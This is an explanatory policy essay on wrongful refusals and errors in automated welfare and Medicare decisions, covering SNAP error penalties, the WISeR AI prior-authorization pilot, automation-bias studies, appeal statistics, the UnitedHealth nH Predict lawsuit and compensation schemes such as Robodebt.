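Cost also cannot justify refusing a claimant the agency knows is entitled, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. The formula can help decide only how much evidence to require when the facts are in doubt. Standards of proof already do this. Deciding for the more likely version sets the threshold at 50% and gives the two errors equal weight. SNAP's higher standard for fraud gives more weight to a false finding of fraud than to a missed case.

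### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and its critics

American courts similarly weigh the claimant's interest and the risk of error against the cost to the government when they decide what procedures the Constitution requires (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976).

Although this test concerns the value of a safeguard and the threshold concerns a single decision, the arithmetic is related. Suppose that a hearing before stopping benefits costs 400 per case, including the benefits paid in the meantime, and prevents one wrongful decision in every ten cases. Preventing each error therefore costs 4,000, so the hearing is worthwhile if A is higher than that.

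The Court had no agreed numbers for such a calculation. The parties cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. The majority thought that people who lost disability benefits could often turn to other government help. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the claimant, George Eldridge, and his family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed. The majority replied, in effect, that procedures have to suit most cases, so its test has the same problem with averages as the formula.

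That same year, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court valued hearings only for their accuracy. Letting people answer an accusation also treats them with dignity, which matters even if the result stays the same. Cost calculations tend to leave this out because nobody knows how to put a number on it.

However, the majority made a good argument that protecting people who probably don't qualify may leave less money for those who do. This is most convincing when a programme has a fixed budget. When the law promises payment to everyone who qualifies, taxpayers bear most of the extra cost, at least until legislators cut the benefit.

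### Improper payments and fraud

Errors in claimants' favour cost a great deal. US federal agencies estimated that they made about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An improper payment is one that the agency should not have made or that was for the wrong amount. The total also includes payments with too little paperwork to tell whether they were right, so it covers underpayments, staff mistakes and missing documents as well as fraud.

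In 2024 the GAO estimated that fraud, which involves deliberate deception, costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. The estimate used data from 2018 to 2022, when pandemic spending was high. It is more than the total for improper payments because the GAO used a different method and covered more of the government's spending. Subtracting one from the other would not show how much agencies lose to honest mistakes. Both totals include payments to businesses such as contractors and hospitals, so they do not measure dishonesty among benefit claimants.

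The Department of Agriculture estimated that states overpaid 9.26% of SNAP benefits in the 2024 financial year and underpaid 1.67%, for a total of roughly $10 billion in errors. These errors include caseworkers' mistakes, so much of the money was not lost to fraud, but the total is still a good reason to check claims carefully.

### What the SNAP error rate counts

The two SNAP figures add up to the payment error rate, which was 10.93% in 2024. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains how the government calculates this rate. Each month, states take a random sample of households that receive SNAP. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and work out the correct benefit. If the benefit paid differs from the correct one by more than a set amount, which was $56 in 2024, they count the difference as an error.

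Like the published rate for unemployment insurance, the SNAP rate leaves out people the state wrongly refused. If a state pays a family $200 when it owes them $300, the missing $100 counts as an error, but if it refuses the family altogether, the missing $300 does not.

The Department of Agriculture measures wrongful refusals separately, in the case and procedural error rate, which covers households whose benefits a state refused, suspended or ended. The rate also counts procedural faults such as an unclear notice, so it does not measure how many eligible people lost benefits. A state with a poor result may have to write an improvement plan, but it faces no financial penalty.

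Payment errors will soon cost states far more. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 budget law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of that cost starting in October 2027. The table applies the law's scale to a hypothetical state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost to the state |
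|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

At the 6% line, eliminating $2 million of errors could save this state $100 million. Suppose its error rate is 6.2%, or $124 million in errors, and it then demands so many documents that it turns away applicants who would have received $40 million, including $10 million in overpayments. The rate falls to 5.8%, and the state avoids the entire $100 million bill. Eligible families lose $30 million in benefits, which the error rate does not count.

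The new cost sharing also means that a state can save money by having fewer people on SNAP. A state that pays 15% of benefits saves $45 a month by refusing a family entitled to $300. It saved nothing on benefits when the federal government paid for them in full.

States can reduce their error rates honestly. As Chohlas-Wood describes, they are training staff, writing clearer instructions, modernising their computer systems and checking applications again before paying. Developers are also proposing AI tools for these checks. Underpayments count towards the rate, so a state has no reason to underpay the people it accepts. But staff checks cost money, and refusing people who struggle with paperwork can be cheap, as Missouri's phone queues showed. Some states have even considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP, and a state that left would have no payment errors.

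States are already under this pressure because each can base its first bill on its error rate from 2025 or 2026. Congress delayed payment by one or two years for states with the highest rates, about 13.3% or more in either year. During that delay, a state with a 14% error rate could pay nothing while a state with a 12% rate pays the maximum share.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has a pilot called WISeR that pays private companies to review treatment requests using AI. Traditional Medicare, the part run by the government, has rarely made doctors ask permission in advance. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that since 1 January 2026 it has applied the new reviews to more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators, in Arizona,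 New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate by KFF, a health policy organisation, that the reviews will affect 207,500 people in the first year.

Doctors can request approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers, so refusing a treatment that meets the existing criteria is an error against the claimant.

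The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, bases the companies' pay on their refusals. Suppose a treatment typically costs Medicare $4,000. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation:

- CMS subtracts a discount for savings that its ordinary contractors were already making. If they refused 10% of such claims in 2025, $3,600 remains.
- The company receives 25% of that, or $900.
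- CMS reduces the payment by up to 10% if the company scores poorly on quality, which leaves at least $810.

*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) puts the companies' share at up to 20%, but the May 2026 edition of the guide sets it at 25%.

A company earns nothing for an approval. It also loses its fee for a refusal if the doctor wins approval by resubmitting the request within 120 days, or if someone wins an appeal after Medicare refuses to pay the bill. It can earn only one fee per patient for each service and must pay for reviewing resubmissions. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules encourage companies to decide correctly the first time.

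That argument has some merit, because a refusal that the doctor contests can cost the company money. But if the doctor and patient give up, the company earns the same $900 from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one. It also doesn't bear the patient's pain or pay for unnecessary treatment.

The quality penalty is too small to make much difference. A company with 1,000 such refusals and a good score would earn $900,000. If it refused another 200 eligible patients who didn't contest the decision, and its score fell to the lowest band, it would earn $972,000. CMS has stronger sanctions, including withholding payment and removing the company from the pilot, but it has to detect the wrongful refusals first.

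According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the contractors that normally review Medicare claims are paid by CMS for the cost of their reviews. They are paid whether or not they deny claims.

WISeR also has a safeguard that treats the two errors differently. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that AI may approve a request on its own but may not refuse one without a clinician's review. However, the clinician works for a company that earns money when the refusal stands.

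### Refusals and delays in 2026

The most complete evidence about the pilot comes from a public-records lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes unrestricted use of automated decisions. Companies are supposed to answer ordinary requests within three days. In the records, EFF found that many answers were late and that one request had waited 83 days.

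CMS complained to four of the six companies between January and March. According to Hanson, CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases had been awaiting decision letters, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health in Washington, and it threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer in Ohio, which had missed two deadlines for its online portal. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed schedule.

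About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. According to the EFF records, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This would have put the risk of the unfinished system on Medicare rather than patients. But Ohio doctors reported long waits for answers, and one medical provider described three patients in severe pain crying as they waited to hear about a spinal procedure.

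Some of these delays had little to do with AI. PYMNTS reports that doctors in Arizona who had received approval were then refused payment because Medicare had not yet issued a tracking number. A delay affects the patient in the same way whatever its cause. A late approval can also cause much of the same harm as a refusal, even though it isn't counted as one.

Accounts of the delays in Washington differ. Virtix Health says its average response time peaked at 8.97 days and fell to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. The state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Both accounts could be true if Virtix timed each response and the hospitals timed the whole process, including resubmissions. Senator Cantwell's office identified as another possible cause that the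 company's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a request could stall when that person was away.

The number of refusals is also unclear. EFF says two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, whereas Terzo, drawing on the same lawsuit, counts 5,944 refusals by two companies. EFF also reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS. On those figures, more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. Some of these requests probably lacked documents at first, but the patients still had to wait for treatment that Medicare covered.

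By comparison, private insurers refused 12% of requests in 2025 under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. WISeR covers procedures that CMS already considered prone to overuse, so a higher refusal rate does not prove that its companies are wrongly refusing people. Hanson points out that the letters from CMS also don't show how many patients lost care they needed. Finding that out would require independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals and approvals.

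### The government's case for WISeR

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials argue advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the pilot "horrendous". The government's best argument is that unnecessary treatment can hurt patients as well as taxpayers. A needless operation carries medical risks, so F is higher here than when a benefits agency overpays someone.

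Automation could also make approvals faster. CMS's *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans told the agency they could approve requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear. From July 2026, CMS planned to exempt doctors from review if they had made at least ten requests and won approval for 90% of them, which would spare their patients the review too.

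The savings are less certain. According to CEPR, a think tank that criticises the pilot, CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on care with little or no clinical benefit. The estimate measures poor value, not fraud or improper payment. A treatment of little benefit may still meet Medicare's coverage criteria. If it does, a company that refuses it only because of its low value is denying the patient care they are entitled to.

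Much of the recent growth in spending on the selected services comes from skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes this growth largely to rising prices, which advance approval does not affect. In January 2026, CMS introduced a separate nationwide pricing rule that it expects to cut spending on these products by nearly 90%. The rule is likely to save far more than WISeR without making patients wait for approval.

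In June 2026, a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the ban stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against considering a Democratic resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that has kept it running expires on 11 December.

A 2025 planning document released to EFF lists services that CMS could add later, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Wrongly refusing or delaying these could harm a patient far more than delaying a back injection, so a reviewer should need stronger evidence before refusing them. Under the present payment formula, a more expensive treatment would mainly mean a larger fee for refusing it.

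## Whether staff checks and appeals catch the errors

Medicare's WISeR pilot has two safeguards that most automated systems share. A clinician has to review any refusal the AI suggests, and the doctor or patient can contest it. These safeguards catch an error only if staff notice it or the person it harms complains.

### Following the software and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves a false fraud flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, such as a warning about an underpayment.

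*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often West Point military cadets and the American public followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. Neither group was deciding benefit claims, so these percentages are weak evidence of how staff in a benefits office would act.

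Officials also use advice selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That is sensible if extreme scores are reliable, but it means that errors have the most influence when they produce extreme scores.

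Staff can catch bad scores in the right conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the risk scores that had been calculated wrongly. They could compare the score with other information about the family, which a benefits officer who has only a data match cannot do. The paper also cites earlier research linking overreliance on automated tools to complex tasks and time pressure, both common in benefits offices.

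### When the chatbot is wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%.

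To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that sometimes came with one. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these questions correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Experience made little difference. Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They ignored good advice too, getting only 65% of hard questions right with a chatbot that was always correct.

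The table also shows roughly how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If a share p of its suggestions is correct, caseworkers should get 85p + 30(1 − p) per cent of easy questions right. That exceeds the 75% they got right alone only if p is above about 82%. For hard questions, the threshold is about 16%. These estimates assume that a wrong suggestion lowers caseworkers' accuracy by the same amount whatever the chatbot's overall record, which fits the finding that caseworkers did not adjust their trust to its quality.

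A real chatbot built by Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the researchers asked a subset of these questions in open-ended form, its score on them fell from 85% to 76%. The chatbot may do better on easy questions than on average, but an agency should check that before giving it to staff who already know the answers.

In real work, a wrong answer could lead a caseworker to tell an eligible client that there is no point in applying. If the client then did not apply, there would be no refusal for the agency to check or the client to appeal.

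Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes the same trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline. The paper reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%. This is probably a relative figure, since a rise of 21 percentage points from 49% is an increase of about 43%.

### Colorado's trial with unemployment staff

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with officials who decide claims. When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit after quitting, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker and the employer why the job ended. The model suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit.

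Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool one week and working without it the next. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. The state's quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality.

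The tool looked much better when compared with the state's old files. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions staff had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. However, they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, and they had no backlog and knew researchers were studying their work. An agency that only surveyed its staff or compared the tool with old files would have wrongly concluded that the tool improved these adjudicators' work.

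The tool may still help some staff, though the evidence comes from only two adjudicators. Both said it often gave them new topics, and they wrote clearly better questions with it, which closed the gap between them and their colleagues. The reviewers judged the questions, not the final decisions, so the trial doesn't show whether more claimants would have received the right result.

### Green's case against oversight rules

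Many governments allow algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require staff to have discretion to override the result, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

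Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations do not reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

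His second argument is that oversight rules can make a bad system politically acceptable. Legislators who would otherwise reject a faulty algorithm may allow it because a person has the final say. When the algorithm fails, the agency can blame that person instead of the managers who chose it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service said the result was just a "second opinion" that staff would review.

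Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

The British Child Benefit suspensions support Green's argument, since staff approved every one using incomplete travel records. But he goes too far when he says that an algorithm needing many overrides should be improved or abandoned. A tool can work for most people and still fail those with unusual conditions, so there is good reason to allow overrides in Australian aged care. The Allegheny staff also show that some checks work.

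His demand for evidence is harder to dispute. An agency could add test cases to its staff's ordinary work, each with a recommendation known to be wrong, and count how many the staff catch. If they catch three in ten, their approval is a weak safeguard.

### A simulation of AI flags for SNAP

AI could also check staff's work. States facing the new penalties for SNAP errors want to correct mistakes before paying benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated how a language model might help, but no AI read any case files in the study.

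In the imagined system, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, and a language model then compares the documents in the file with what the caseworker entered and checks the result against the state's written policy. If a payslip shows $1,450 and the caseworker typed $1,540, the model flags the difference for an experienced reviewer. It could not find a job if the applicant never mentioned it and nothing in the file pointed to it.

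Chohlas-Wood's simulation started with the errors that auditors had found in 2024 cases and assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the detectable ones. It added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were right. It also assumed that a reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Reviewers who checked every flag would therefore correct 64% of the detectable errors.

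The main alternative, the risk scores that many states already use, does not show reviewers where in a file to look. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer would take ten minutes to search each part of a selected file, such as earned income, and would have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

In combined review, reviewers first check the flagged cases, starting with those at highest risk, and then search the cases without flags. The simulation covered 26 states and Washington, DC, all with error rates of at least 6%, the level at which the penalties start.

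| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Combined | 26 |

In the 25 places where combined review and risk scores alone both reached the target, combined review cost about one-seventh as much at the median. These costs include reviewers' time, but not developing the software or correcting the errors reviewers found.

Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Checking 100 flags takes 500 minutes and corrects 64 errors, or about eight minutes per correction. If one in five of the file sections chosen by risk score contains an error, searching 100 sections would take 1,000 minutes and correct the errors in ten of them, or 100 minutes per correction.

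Combined review remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions. The results for flags alone were less stable, with between 14 and 27 jurisdictions falling below 6%, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

In the simulation, reviewers also dismiss every false flag, losing only five minutes on each. The Los Angeles trial suggests that reviewers might believe some false flags. If they accepted half of them, every 100 flags would correct 64 errors and create ten new ones.

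The most serious omission is families that the state wrongly refused, who are missing from both the public data and the official error rate. The simulation also did not measure delays or extra requests for documents, which false flags could increase. A real AI system could match every assumption in the simulation and still leave more eligible families without food assistance. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring these effects in practice. States could use the same software to look for wrongful refusals, but the new penalties give them no financial reason to do so.

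### What a reversal rate leaves out

Appeals mostly correct errors that hurt claimants, because a claimant who receives too much has no reason to appeal. Unemployment insurance is an exception, since former employers can appeal too. The reversal rate is also a poor guide to how often an agency wrongly refuses people, because it depends on who appeals. The following example illustrates this with two invented agencies and assumes that the tribunal always decides correctly.

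| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 90 | 300 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 69% | 21% |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 10% | 40% |

At Agency A, 20% of wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 1% of those correctly refused. Agency B deals with people who are often too ill to appeal, and only 2% of those it wrongly refuses do so, compared with 5% of those it correctly refuses. Agency B makes four times as many errors as Agency A, though its appeals make it seem more accurate. After appeals, 3,920 of Agency B's errors remain uncorrected.

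Few people appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the private insurers in Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Only about 12% of these denials led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If the reversals were correct, at least about 10% of all the denials were wrong. If one in five of the uncontested denials was also wrong, the total would be about 27%, but the appeals data cannot test that guess.

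These figures also don't show who appeals. To appeal, people must receive a notice, have time to respond and often reach the agency by phone. Daw and colleagues found that callers to Missouri's SNAP call centres gave up on an average of 54.5% of calls. Someone who cannot get through to apply may also struggle to appeal, so the people with the worst experience of an agency could be missing from its appeal statistics.

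### The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and others sued the parent company, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others.

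The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people have since repeated the 90% figure as the algorithm's error rate. On the alleged figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. The 90% figure therefore does not show that nH Predict is usually wrong. Patients who did not appeal may still have disagreed with its results.

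UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, internal documents show that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to averages rather than to each stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Automation bias would hardly matter in such a workplace, because even staff who saw an error would have reason to follow the prediction.

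A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor formally made each decision without having time to read the file.

The UnitedHealth case has not established whether the 90% figure is right. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported that the judge had allowed breach-of-contract claims to proceed. In March 2026, the judge ordered the company to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

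The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth has also asked to add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that challenge prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed this request in August, arguing that the deadline for it had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

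### Checks that do not wait for complaints

An agency can audit a random sample of refusals, as American unemployment insurance already does, to detect errors affecting people who never appeal. If auditors re-examined 400 refusals and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about three percentage points.

The auditors have to contact claimants and look for new evidence. If they only read the file, they may confirm that a Missouri applicant missed the interview without learning that she phoned ten times. A general sample can also miss problems in small groups. If people with a particular illness make up 1% of refusals, a sample of 400 refusals would include about four of them. Auditors should therefore sample extra cases from groups that the system is likely to fail.

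In a blind second decision, another official decides the same case without seeing the first decision or the computer's recommendation. If the two officials often disagree, the result depends partly on who handles the case. To measure automation bias, the agency could show the recommendation to half of the second officials, chosen at random. If officials refused 40% of claims with the recommendation and 30% without it, the recommendation would be changing decisions, and a closer review could establish whether it was improving them.

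Comparing two officials' decisions on the same claim cannot detect an error that misleads both. If each official wrongly refused one eligible person in ten, for unrelated reasons, then out of every 100 eligible people they would both refuse one and disagree about 18. But if the tax file lists a job that does not exist, both may refuse the claimant, and their agreement would make the refusal look correct. Finding that error requires a payslip or a call to the employer.

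Publishing errors in both directions would let outsiders see whether an agency has reduced overpayments by refusing more eligible people. The figures have to count wrongful refusals separately from procedural errors, such as a badly written letter to an ineligible family. Magesh and colleagues cite a figure of 44% for incorrect denials of SNAP food assistance, but this probably comes from the case and procedural error rate, which is not limited to wrongful refusals.

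Claimants cannot learn from published totals whether their own refusals were wrong, and an agency that audits itself has an interest in finding few wrongful refusals. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample of cases, and the agency should reopen every case in which the auditor finds an error.

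## Who pays after an error is found

A refund after a wrong decision covers only the money taken. By the time a tribunal cancelled a false debt against Mara, an invented claimant, the agency had withheld 100 a month from her rent support for five months. She gets that 500 back, but she may also have paid late fees or borrowed money to cover the rent, and she spent those months worrying about eviction. She would usually need to make a separate claim for those losses and the distress.

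Michigan took part of David Vela's wages after claiming he owed more than $25,000 for unemployment fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*. He said he had to work 12-hour days to make up for the lost pay. The state later repaid people like him, but a refund of wages does not compensate for the extra work.

### Robodebt's first settlement

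The Australian government withdrew about A$1.763 billion in Robodebt demands and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected from about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,970 each. In 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of another A$112 million. Because the government had already refunded most of the money, he treated the remaining claims mainly as claims for interest. He thought the claims for distress were weak because he doubted that the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care.

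About 394,000 people shared what was left of the settlement after A$8.4 million in legal costs. In 2022 they received an average of around A$263 each, which is what A$1,970 would earn at 5% simple interest over two years and eight months.

Another 202,000 people received no money and lost the right to sue over the same matter. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other records that they had supplied themselves.

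### The Knox settlement

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024, Nathan Knox and another claimant asked the court to reopen the case so they could argue that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. To prove this, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or did not care whether it was.

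The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million without admitting liability (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Beach approved the settlement in June (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Of the total, A$475 million is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

Anyone the government took money from can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence. Beach reasoned that losing the money had very likely caused them at least some stress. People who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused some other loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$20,000 for distress linked to a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close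 to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

For these larger sums, claimants again have to provide evidence from years ago. One objector argued that people in severe hardship could not afford medical help at the time and so have no records of the harm. Beach expected the law firm running the scheme to take "a sensible approach" to missing documents.

About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). If they claim the whole fund, they will get an average of about A$3,500 each. Omni Bridgeway, which helped pay for the litigation in return for a share of the proceeds, had asked for A$71.25 million. Beach accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without the company's support but allowed it only A$35 million. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court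 over payout* (2026) reports that Omni Bridgeway is appealing. If it won the full amount, the average claimant would get A$290 less.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028. Someone who got a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for an individual payment.

Under ordinary rules, the government could have recovered part of the compensation by reducing people's benefits. On 17 September 2026, Parliament passed a law to prevent this, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The Department of Social Services promises a separate income tax exemption by mid-2027 in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Recipients still have to report changes in their savings, so compensation they leave in the bank could affect their benefits.

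SBS News puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the withdrawn debts plus both settlements. Most of that total is the withdrawn debts, which the government had no right to collect on the basis it asserted. Taxpayers pay for the two settlements, which come to A$660.5 million, and for running and unwinding the scheme.

### Michigan's cut-off date

Michigan's US$20 million settlement was in addition to earlier refunds. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation, and that about 3,200 people were due to receive payments within months. The average payment was US$6,250 before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer said that all the claimants would recover more than they had lost, with additional money for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

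The 3,200 were fewer than one in ten of the people whose fraud findings the state had reversed. Some of the others had never lost any money, and some had first lost money before the cut-off date of 9 March 2015. If the state seized one person's tax refund on 8 March and another's the next day, only the second could get damages.

Time limits protect defendants from answering old claims after evidence has disappeared. This protection makes less sense when the defendant is the agency that kept the records and the claimant may never have received its letters. The limit could instead run from the day the agency admits its mistake.

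### The Dutch flat payment

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefit scandal, even if the parent had lost far less. Parents with greater losses could claim more. The government also cancelled debts to public bodies, paid off many private ones and later compensated the victims' children.

Parents did not have to prove each loss to get the flat payment, but staff still had to decide who was a victim. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, and the government eventually recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Parents who claimed larger losses faced long queues, and the work was still unfinished in 2025.

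The expected cost grew from about €500 million to more than €5 billion. Paying 40,000 parents a flat €30,000 each costs €1.2 billion, which explains only part of the increase. Larger awards, debt relief, payments to family members and the cost of assessing claims make up much of the rest.

### Compensation for cancelled jobseeker payments

Australia's employment department (DEWR) is compensating job seekers through a government scheme for harm caused by an agency's own mistakes. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists two kinds of cancellation. In one, officials may not have used their discretion when penalising people for refusing or losing a job. In the other, people had four weeks to meet a requirement, but because of an IT fault the department generally cancelled their payments before the four weeks were up.

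The department began emailing likely victims in October 2026. They still have to apply, but a written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit and up to A$250 in other losses. Larger claims need documents. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* accepts that the department was at fault and promises to keep requests for evidence to a minimum. The department aims to decide within 90 days.

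This scheme doesn't pay for stress or humiliation unless they are part of a physical or psychiatric injury. A Robodebt victim can get up to A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss, but a job seeker who spent a month unable to buy food can't get anything for the distress alone.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended compensation in August 2025, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The first invitations went out more than a year later, the same month DEWR resumed the four-week cancellations.

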